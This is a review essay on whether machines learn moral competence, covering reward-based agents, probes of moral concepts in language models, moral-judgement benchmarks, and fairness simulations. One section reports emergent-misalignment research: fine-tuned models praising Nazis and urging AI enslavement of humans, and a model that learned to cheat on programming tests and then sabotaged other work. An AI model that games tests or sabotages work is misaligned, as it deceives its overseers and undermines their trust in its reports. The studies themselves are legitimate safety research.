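Researchers can't rely on people's own word for whether they care about what is right. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) give the example of a man who may be volunteering at a charity to impress a woman he is dating. If she moves to another shift and he stops turning up, his motive becomes fairly clear. If he still turns up when the shifts get longer, he probably cares about the work. At Google DeepMind, they built a test on this idea that uses only behaviour, so in principle it works for both people and machines.

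Their machines were learning programs, or agents, in a simple video game about picking fruit. A tall agent can reach every tree and shrub, and can eat anything it picks. A short agent can reach only shrubs, fails to grasp the fruit 70% of the time, and can digest only the yellow kind. The tall agent sees all fruit as the same colour, so it has to watch what the short one tries to pick to find out what it needs. In an act of helping, the short agent tries for a yellow fruit and fails, the tall one picks the fruit and drops it, and the short one eats it.

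Mao and colleagues made helping a sacrifice by putting a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent can live well on red fruit, and it eats nothing while it crosses the desert. They trained the agents with deserts up to 15 squares wide and tested them with deserts up to 20, including widths they had not encountered in training. Training stopped before the test, so any change in behaviour came from the agents applying what they had already learned to the new distance.

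The tall agents were not equally selfish, because the researchers had given them different reward functions:

reward = fruit eaten − β × (own recent total − partner's recent total)

The second part applies only when the tall agent is ahead, as when its recent total is 10 and the short agent's is 4. A larger β increases the penalty for being ahead. The recent totals fade over time, so a fruit counts for about half as much after 27 steps.

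| Agent | β | Penalty for being 6 ahead | Helping as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 4.5 | Fell, but stayed highest |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | Consistently lower than A |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5 | Stopped once there was any extra cost |

The test ranked the agents as their reward functions would suggest, which is a useful check on the method. But we can learn little from it about how an agent could *learn* to care, because the researchers wrote the concern into the reward. They describe the three values of β as representing different innate tendencies, which is much closer to Byrnes's picture than to one in which concern grows out of rewards for eating fruit. The concern is also odd, because the formula penalises inequality, which an agent can reduce by eating less as well as by helping.

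Mao and colleagues do not conclude that agent A is more moral than agent C. An agent might keep crossing the desert simply because it is bad at adjusting to penalties of any kind. To rule this out, they would have to show that it gives up a morally neutral activity when the penalty for that activity rises, and they had not run that comparison. They also suspect that the tall agents would carry on much as before if the short agent were removed, and continuing with no one there to help would not show generosity.

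The comparison with a neutral activity would show that an agent wants something in particular, but not that its motive is good. People will endure great hardship for revenge, or to win the approval of someone who despises them. A better test would also vary what the help achieves. An agent that cares about the short one should cross a wide desert when the short one is starving, but stay at home when the short one has plenty.

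Later experiments have built moral motives into language models in a similar way. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some versions of the model lost points for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, while others gained points for the two players' combined score. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the new strategies carried over to other games of the same type. As in the fruit game, though, the researchers chose the motive, and they measured the model's behavior without gradually increasing what it gave up by cooperating.

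### When one bad habit spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues found that a language model could acquire a general disposition that nobody had written into its training. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics.

The researchers then asked the model other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It said that machines should enslave people, praised Nazis, and suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 6% of the time. The researchers called this effect emergent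 misalignment.

The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on computer security. This copy gave almost no harmful answers, so the code alone didn't cause the change. It mattered whether writing the code deceived somebody, although the training data didn't label that distinction.

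Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues later found a similar effect in models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. These models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The researchers identified how one of them had changed internally, and reversing that change in models trained on other kinds of bad advice made those models behave better too. They could train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise only by adding a penalty for changing its other answers. Without the penalty, training tended to make the model behave badly in general, apparently because a single shift towards bad behaviour fits the examples more efficiently than a special exception for medicine.

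Researchers at OpenAI identified one form this shift can take. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on passages quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned one reduced them. This suggests that the training leads the model to write as a certain type of person would. In the text the model learned from, a helper who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be a villain than an otherwise conscientious engineer.

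An experiment at Anthropic fits this explanation. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, and it then began to sabotage other work too. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on those tests, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similarly, a person who cheats because she was asked to as an exercise hasn't shown that she is dishonest.

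These results are good evidence that a learner trained mainly on text can pick up a broad distinction between good and bad conduct. Insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators have hardly any words in common, yet training a model on the first two makes the third more likely. McDowell's outsider, who can't see what cruel acts share, would not have predicted that. But the model may have learned to distinguish kinds of character rather than right from wrong. Villains in stories are often bad in every way, whereas a real accountant who falsifies the books may be a devoted father who would never recommend an overdose.

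Learning the distinction also doesn't make a model care about what is right. The misaligned models use it to give worse advice, and a model would need much the same distinction to give better advice. Aristotle would have recognised part of this, since he thought people become just or unjust by acting justly or unjustly. But he expected character, once formed, to be hard to change, whereas the OpenAI researchers got their misaligned model to behave well again by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

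## Have language models acquired moral competence from text?

A model that starts praising dictators after training on insecure code must already distinguish good conduct from bad in some way. Moral competence requires much more. A competent judge also notices which facts of a case matter, weighs them sensibly, and bases her verdict on them. Researchers have looked for these abilities in both models' internal workings and their answers.

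### Moral directions

Each layer of a language model represents every word in a sentence as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple program trained to read one piece of information from these lists. To find out whether a model represents unfairness, for example, a researcher runs the model on sentences that describe unfair acts and sentences that don't, and records the numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the sentence unfair if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until most of the labels are right. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the numbers must contain information about unfairness.

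Each list is a point in a space, like the activity patterns in Churchland's account of the brain, and the probe's weights define a direction in that space. The further a sentence lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe labels it unfair. A researcher can train one probe for unfairness and another for disloyalty, then compare their directions, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

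*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares six such directions in three small open base models, which learn to predict text and get no later training on human ratings. The six categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human morality rests on a few innate concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a morally loaded sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

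The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, because all six probes would find the same direction, and close to 0 if it represented care and loyalty as unrelated subjects. In the main model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the mean cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are mostly separate but partly aligned. Six probes for non-moral features (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had a mean cosine of 0.013, an angle of almost exactly 90 degrees.

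The institute that built the model, Ai2, also publishes copies that it saved during training. These show when the pattern appeared.

| Training step | Mean cosine between moral directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The shared component formed within the first few thousand steps, and the directions then became slightly less similar. The training text had no moral labels, so a small model can learn to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, and to represent different moral concerns as related, just by predicting text.

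It is less clear that the six directions have morality in common. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would separate morality from emotion. The non-moral features are also a poor comparison because tense and topic have little to do with each other, whereas care and fairness belong to the same subject. Probes for six breeds of dog would presumably point in similar directions too, because all six would respond to the subject of dogs.

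The directions also depended heavily on the sentences that produced them. In a larger model, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the direction for care from a published set of vignettes (short written scenarios). Its cosine with the direction for care from the original sentences was only 0.19. By the same method, directions for *different* concerns within the original sentences had a mean cosine of about 0.4, so they were, on average, more alike than the two directions for care. The published set supplied only five vignettes per concern, so noise probably explains part of this result, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

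A further experiment used 300 short dilemmas, each setting two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of the direction for the dilemma, compared with about 4% for pairs of unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents moral conflict itself, but concedes that much of the gap is probably due to style, since the dilemmas read like little stories and the original sentences read like plain statements.

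Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They contrasted each kind of moral violation with other kinds, or with breaches of social convention like those in Turiel's experiments, rather than with neutral sentences. This makes it harder to mistake emotion for morality, since both sets of sentences describe somebody doing something wrong. They also ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and report that the models separated the posts much as people did. Base models already had this structure, and later training changed parts of it.

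A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Yu and colleagues therefore pushed a model's activity along one of the moral directions while it was answering questions, and its moral judgements shifted in the expected way. This is much better evidence than a probe alone that these directions help to produce the answers.

Even so, the categories come partly from the researchers. A probe for loyalty will find whatever best separates the loyalty sentences from the others, whether or not the model groups sentences that way. When Reblitz-Richardson used a program to sort the larger model's representations of moral sentences without the labels, the groups hardly matched the six concerns, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

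### A case that only looks like incest

A model could represent all of these concerns and still produce moral answers that merely resemble ones in its training text. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. They used the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning morally or only imitating moral reasoning.

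In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal the only drug that could save his dying wife, which costs twice as much as he can raise. Textbooks and websites have discussed this case for decades, so a model can give a thoughtful answer by recombining what others have written. A good answer is therefore poor evidence that the model could handle a case nobody has written about.

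Haas and her colleagues propose testing models with cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and whose surface features suggest the wrong judgment. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The story sounds like incest because it involves close relatives and reproduction. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the donor and the mother aren't related by blood, so the usual objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be responding to the words of the story and not to whether those objections apply. Someone who understands the objections could see that they don't apply and still have a different worry, such as that the man raising the child would also be the child's half-brother.

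But one correct answer would not prove much. The model might have no strong reaction to the story, and once the example is famous, later models will train on discussions of it. A better test is to change one fact and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Suppose the donor is the *wife's* father instead of the husband's. The wording hardly changes, but the child's genetic parents are now a woman and her own father, so one of the main objections to incest applies. A model that gives both arrangements the same verdict has missed this difference.

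Few evaluations have been this demanding. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical abilities of language models. The vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the relevant facts, and most compared the models' answers with a supposed ground truth, as the tests of Delphi did.

### Finding the facts that matter

In a typical ready-made scenario, a company sends a popular technology reviewer a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company. The scenario includes only details that matter to her decision. In real life, she would also have a deadline, a broken microphone and a cousin who likes the product, and she would have to work out for herself which of these to ignore.

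Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this tidying helps models. Both tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research, including the Heinz dilemma. The models and 22 members of the public answered questions about the vignettes, which covered the five abilities in Kilov and colleagues' account of competence. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each ability.

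The second experiment used 12 new vignettes based on an unpublished collection of realistic stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and deliberately included irrelevant details. This time professional philosophers answered too, and 586 new raters compared the answers.

From the comparisons, the researchers calculated a score β for each model relative to the public. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is

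1 / (1 + e^(−β)),

so a score of 0 means an even chance, and 0.33 means 58%. These are the scores for identifying the morally relevant features, with the chance of beating the human answer in brackets:

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
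| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |

On the published vignettes, no model did clearly worse than the public on any of the five abilities. On the new ones, Claude (−0.34) and Gemini (−0.17) also did worse at weighting the features. But no model differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information. So the models mostly had trouble picking out what matters and judging how much it matters. Guarini did both tasks for his network before training began.

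Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which rather overstates it, because even Claude's answers won about two comparisons in five. The second experiment also included 35 comparisons with the public, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, and DeepSeek's small deficit could easily be one of them.

The cause of the drop is uncertain too, because the new vignettes differed from the old ones in several ways. They were unpublished, plainly worded and full of irrelevant detail, and their raters were mostly British instead of mostly North American. Researchers could isolate the effect of the irrelevant detail by testing the same new vignette with and without it.

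The human answers were better than an average person's because the researchers collected several for each vignette and chose the best, whereas they used each model's first answer. The models were therefore compared with roughly the best of five people, which makes their results on the published vignettes more impressive and their results on the new ones less damning.

The philosophers' results raise a more serious doubt, because the philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Moral philosophers may be no better at this, but ordinary raters may also be unable to recognise better moral reasoning, or may not prefer it. In that case, the models' scores partly measure how much the public likes their answers. Kilov and colleagues accept that differences in style may have influenced the raters, and suggest having a model rewrite the human answers so that all the answers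 sound alike.

All six models had successors by the time Kilov and colleagues published the work in July 2026. The results are still a good reason to distrust tests that use ready-made scenarios, but they provide little evidence about how well newer models pick out the relevant facts.

### Lofty reasons

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models give for their answers to six classic dilemmas. It tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller Ministral 8B, and used other language models to place each answer on Kohlberg's scale of moral development. On this scale, people appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to other people's expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as human rights at Stages 5 and 6.

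Kasat and colleagues found that 86% of the models' answers were at Stages 5 and 6 and 10% were at Stage 4. In the human figures they use for comparison, only about 20% of reasoning is at Stages 5 and 6 and about half is at Stage 4. Asking a model to think step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training on human approval has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

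A duller explanation is that models learn from writing, and people who write about Heinz probably discuss rights and principles more than they would if an interviewer asked them on the spot. Kasat and colleagues also make too much of the fact that each model stayed at about the same stage across all six dilemmas. They argue that a system with identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about those problems, but the models' outputs only shared the same general kind of reason, as a philosopher's answers to the six dilemmas probably would.

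The evidence that human approval is responsible is also weak. As a partial comparison, the researchers say that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, has lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts. But its mean stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size.

Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. The mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, both of which had extra training in reasoning. If a model's reasons don't fit its choices, the reasons probably did not produce the choices.

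However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. A person at a lower stage may say that Heinz should steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife, or that he shouldn't because he could go to prison. A person at a higher stage may say that he should because life matters more than property, or that he shouldn't because laws protect everyone. It is therefore hard to know what a mismatch between reasons and choices means. For most of the models, though, the two were fairly closely associated.

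The benchmark *MOREBENCH* (2025) is used to assess reasons without ranking them by stage. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show affection. Each checklist has at least 20 items, weighted by the experts. Some are things a good answer should include, such as an important consideration, and others are mistakes it should avoid. A language model checks the tested model's reasoning against the list.

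Scoring answers against checklists avoids assuming that every dilemma has one right answer. In a trial, experts wrote the best arguments they could for opposite conclusions, and the two sides had nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. But those scores also suggest that the checklists penalise short answers, since the experts wrote about 500 words and still got little more than half marks. A wise friend who saw that only one thing mattered, and said just that, might score poorly. *MOREBENCH* has a second scoring method that corrects for length, but it penalises long answers without rewarding a good choice of what to leave out.

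The models tested on *MOREBENCH* include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did. So moral reasoning, at least as these checklists measure it, doesn't automatically improve with skill at other kinds of problem. The models also favoured certain moral theories, particularly Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. For closed models such as GPT-5, though, developers usually release only a summary of the model's thinking, so the scores may be based on a tidied version of it.

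### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may not show what produced its verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. A tester can instead change the facts of a case and see whether the verdict changes. A competent judge should respond to changes in relevant facts but not irrelevant ones.

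Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' judgements depend on the irrelevant order in which two options are listed, and whether those judgements fit any ranking. To fit a ranking, judgements must be transitive, meaning that they don't form circles. For example, someone who thinks that theft is worse than insulting a teacher, and that insulting a teacher is worse than missing a family funeral, should also think that theft is worse than missing the funeral. If she says the opposite, her judgements form a circle, and no ranking from bad to worse can describe them.

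The researchers questioned GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast between January and April 2026. Each set of vignettes described seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, which makes 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which act was worse, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each digit. They used six sets of varying severity and presented each pair in both orders, giving 12 tests per model and 60 in all.

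In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 tests did when the researchers also required every choice to have a probability of at least 90%. Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed, but 36 is far more than chance would produce. There are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 such questions, and only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random answers would pass about one test in 416. The test is also strict, since a single circle fails it even if the model was almost evenly split on the pairs involved.

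The effect of option order is more worrying. Each model was tested on six sets of vignettes, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, swapping the two options changed the ranking or changed whether the answers fitted one at all. In one set, Grok's answers ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the options in one order and as the sixth worst with them swapped. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. Its answers fitted a ranking in 10 of 12 tests, but the ranking stayed the same after the swap in only three of the six sets.

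Favouring one position could even help a model pass. If the questions always list theft before insults, insults before funerals, and theft before funerals, a model that always answers "1" would produce a perfect ranking without considering the acts. Swapping the options would reverse that ranking. A ranking is therefore evidence that a model weighs wrongs against each other only if it stays the same when the options are swapped.

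Averaging can hide these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 tests, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate tests. Researchers often average answers this way to find out what a model values, so they may describe values that the model never consistently applies.

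Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes that do affect people's judgements. They started with 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, then wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. For example, someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for her own child. They tried these on 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, and varied the wording and the order of the options so that neither could account for the results.

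Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so their verdicts aren't fixed reactions to phrases like "illegal medicine". A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size but in a different pattern. People shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close (12 points), then for vivid suffering (about 10) and explicit benefits (8). Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models.

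Whether a model agrees with people's verdicts is a poor guide to whether it responds to the same considerations. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and a small model called OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. Yet when the changes involved benefits or suffering, the smaller model's shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did.

But a model that responds as people do isn't necessarily responding well. A vivid description of screaming may add little new information, so a model that ignored it might be judging better than the people in the survey. Whether someone may break a rule for her own child but not for a stranger's is a moral question. Before counting a shift in a model's judgment as a sign of competence, a tester has to decide whether the change in the scenario ought to matter.

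### What a fair comparison would need

Some of the models' failures may come from how researchers asked the questions. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and recorded the first digit of the output. The researchers leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. It may not help much with every kind of test, since Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they allowed models to reason.

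People are inconsistent too. The order and wording of a question can shift their moral judgements, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. Most people in the trolley survey couldn't justify the distinction they drew, and any reason they gave may have come to them only after they had made the judgement. If failings like these ruled out moral competence, hardly anyone would have it.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects perfect consistency from a model, but similar mistakes can have different causes. A person who changes her answer when the options swap places may be torn between two serious wrongs, while a model might just be more likely to produce the digit "1". A model's mistakes can look more human than they are, so the facsimile problem applies to failures as well as successes.

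On balance, language models have acquired much of what moral competence requires. They represent different moral concerns, explain them fluently, and change their verdicts in response to some morally relevant facts. They are less reliable at finding those facts in a cluttered story and at ignoring the order of the options. It is hard to say how much they learned from text alone, because the models whose answers were tested had all received further training. Only the studies of base models address that question directly, and they test whether a model can tell moral concerns apart, which is much easier than judging a case well.

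A fair comparison between models and people would start with cases that are new to both, and would give both the same chance to think. It would also have to account for memory. A person answering 21 questions in a row can remember earlier answers and try to be consistent with them, but researchers usually put each question to a model in a fresh session, without its earlier answers. They could show the model those answers, or spread a person's questions over several weeks.

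Researchers would also need to compare individuals, because picking the best of several human answers makes people look wiser than they are, and averaging can make anyone look more orderly. Other experiments have found that human moral choices are transitive, but researchers can only estimate the probability of a person's choice from repeated answers, whereas they can read a model's from a single answer. This difference in measurement alone could make people look steadier than models. The answers should also be similar in style, and researchers should check that their scoring can recognise good reasoning. *MOREBENCH* did this by having experts write good, middling and poor answers and confirming that the scores differed.

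It isn't obvious what counts as an individual in a language model. A model learns from millions of writers who disagree with each other, so perhaps its answers should vary as a crowd's would. Haas and her colleagues argue that a model with many different users should be able to accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues tested whether the models' answers could come from a mixture of internally consistent rankings, as if a different person answered each time. The answers fitted such a mixture in only 13 of the 60 tests, so disagreement among the writers doesn't explain most of the inconsistency either.

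## What can artificial moral agents show about human morality?

Even a model that matched people on all of these measures might reach its verdicts in a completely different way. A harbour master with fifty years of tide records can predict tomorrow's high tide without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Researchers therefore need more than accurate predictions from a machine to learn about human morality.

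### From programming Kant to studying people

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips hoped that people who tried to program ethical theories would discover the theories' hidden assumptions. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published a paper on how to build an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that makes moral judgements or acts on moral considerations. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen says he began with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. Bentham's theory tells people to add up pleasures and pains, but the effects of an act go on indefinitely, so the program also needs a rule for when to stop adding.

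Allen and his co-authors also considered a moral version of the Turing test. A judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The test avoids having to decide which moral theory is correct. But it measures moral performance rather than competence, and a machine could fail by being noticeably kinder than the person.

Wendell Wallach and Allen developed these ideas in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They distinguished a top-down approach, in which programmers write moral principles into a machine, from a bottom-up one, in which the machine learns from experience. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) treat these as two ends of a scale and argue that most existing systems are at one end or the other. They favour combining the two, and suggest that simulated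 agents could help philosophers test ethical theories and scientists understand human morality.

The bottom-up approach matters more for moral learning because a machine that acquires moral behaviour might show how a person could acquire it. A program that follows Kant's rules shows at most what those rules imply.

### What building one can teach

The philosopher Fred Dretske titled a 1994 paper "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works". Building a machine tends to expose gaps in a theory that sounded complete. In 2014 Alan Winfield and his colleagues programmed a small robot to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It did well when one was in danger, but when two were, it sometimes dithered between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. The robot needed a way to commit to one rescue, which the seemingly clear instruction to prevent harm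 didn't provide.

The converse of Dretske's title, "If you can make one, you know how it works," is false, since engineers can make language models without knowing how they work. But if a machine that nobody fully understands learns a distinction without an ingredient that people thought essential, that shows the ingredient isn't essential for every learner. Guarini's network, for instance, came to group similar cases together although nobody had told it which cases were similar.

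Researchers can learn most about people by building rival models and finding cases where the models' predictions differ. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *When rules are over-ruled* for judgements about when someone may break a rule. Suppose a film crew offers you £20,000 to let them paint your neighbour's gate blue, and you can't reach him. A strict rule about other people's property forbids it, while weighing gains against losses permits it even if you keep all the money. Levine and colleagues propose that people sometimes imagine what everyone would have agreed to, in which case it matters whether the neighbour gets a decent share. They found that this imagined bargaining explained judgements that neither rules nor outcomes could.

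Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubt that moral machines will teach us much about human morality. In 2018 they objected to Gips's hope, arguing that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Emotion, evolution and irrelevant features of a situation influence people's judgements, so a machine that applies Kant's theory perfectly would be a poor model of a person.

They are right about machines of that kind, but the objection doesn't apply to Levine's models, which describe how people reason and can turn out to be wrong. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Winfield defends building moral machines as a way to find out what a mind needs in order to behave ethically. He thinks it needs to represent itself and others, and to predict the consequences of their actions. He is also sceptical about using such machines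 in the real world. This puts him closer to his critics than it may seem, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to suspend only the sale of robots that supposedly reason about ethics, partly to give academics time to study them.

Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, warns that calling a program a "moral agent" can lead people to credit it with whatever else moral agents have. For example, the robot by the hole was only comparing predicted outcomes, but it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it couldn't make up its mind.

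### Putting a value on fairness

Haas's proposal, published in 2020, starts from psychology instead of ethical theory. She describes "moral gridworlds", small simulated environments in which an agent learns from rewards to respond to moral considerations. Her worked example uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny out of a pound. In experiments, people usually offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often refuse offers below 20%.

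Suppose the proposer is a learning agent with ten coins to divide. It observes its situation, such as the size of the pot and how the last round went, and chooses an offer. It learns from two rewards, one for the coins it keeps and one for fair dealing. Over many rounds, it estimates how much of each reward each offer brings on average. An offer of two coins would leave the agent eight, but responders sometimes refuse it, so say it averages 6 for profit and 0 for fairness. An offer of five averages 5 for profit and 4 for fairness. If the agent weights profit and fairness equally, it will offer five, because that offer's total is 9 and the other's is 6.

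Haas wants the agent to learn to trade profit against fairness, rather than follow a trade-off a designer has fixed. She suggests this approach would also make it easier to add a third value, such as honesty. The game provides a benchmark, and researchers could then look inside the agent to see how it reaches its offers. She doesn't claim that getting an agent to play like a person would in itself explain human fairness.

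The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* describes the view of the human mind on which the proposal depends. Haas thinks people tend to divide the mind into reasoning and feeling, and so overlook something equally basic, assigning value. Value affects even where people look. If the mind can assign value to justice as it does to food, a theory of learning from reward might cover both. In a conference abstract, *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas argues that researchers can use the principles of reward learning to study human moral thinking, then use what they find to design moral machines.

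Evidence from artificial agents can be circular. If researchers assume that people learn fairness from reward, and build a machine that learns fairness from reward, the machine's success doesn't confirm the assumption. It would confirm it only if the machine correctly predicted something about people that a rival theory got wrong. And if a designer rewards the agent for equal splits, the motive comes from the designer, as it did in the fruit game.

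### Fair offers from selfish learners

Haas published a design for a fairness gridworld but no working agent. Mao and colleagues, including Haas, built on that design, but they tested costly helping rather than fairness. The work most similar to her gridworld is a simulation by Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*.

In the simulation, two agents play the ultimatum game with each other up to 200 million times. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pot, and the responder sets the least it will accept at one of the same three levels. Each agent sees what both of them did in the previous round. It keeps one table of estimates for money and another for fairness, and usually picks the action with the highest combined value:

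combined value = (1 − ω) × money value + ω × fairness value

The weight ω runs from 0, for an agent that considers only money, to 1, for one that considers only fairness. Both agents receive a fairness reward whenever their payoffs are equal.

Agents that considered only money already offered an equal split about 85% of the time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, explain why, using an earlier version of the game. When two agents have settled on low offers, the responder sometimes holds out for half because it has learned that larger offers may follow. If the proposer raises its offer to half, they settle on equal splits. If it doesn't, the deals keep failing and the responder goes back to accepting less. Holding out is more worthwhile the lower the offer. Nearly all agents ended up splitting equally when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half did when it was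 0.45. Agents that quickly forgot past rounds or gave little weight to future ones mostly settled for low offers.

So patient, selfish agents can make fair offers without valuing fairness. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people's fairness needs no explanation beyond this kind of learning, but their simulation shows only that such learning could be enough in this game. In many experiments, people play once with a stranger, so a responder gains nothing by teaching the proposer to offer more. And when Zhang and colleagues let the proposer see only its own last offer and rewarded neither agent for fairness, equal splits disappeared.

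A simpler way to separate fairness from bargaining is to take away the responder's right to refuse. An agent that maximizes only its own money should then offer as little as it can. In 1994, Robert Forsythe and three colleagues found that people offered less when the responder couldn't refuse, but many still gave something. Fear of refusal therefore explains only some of people's generosity in the ultimatum game.

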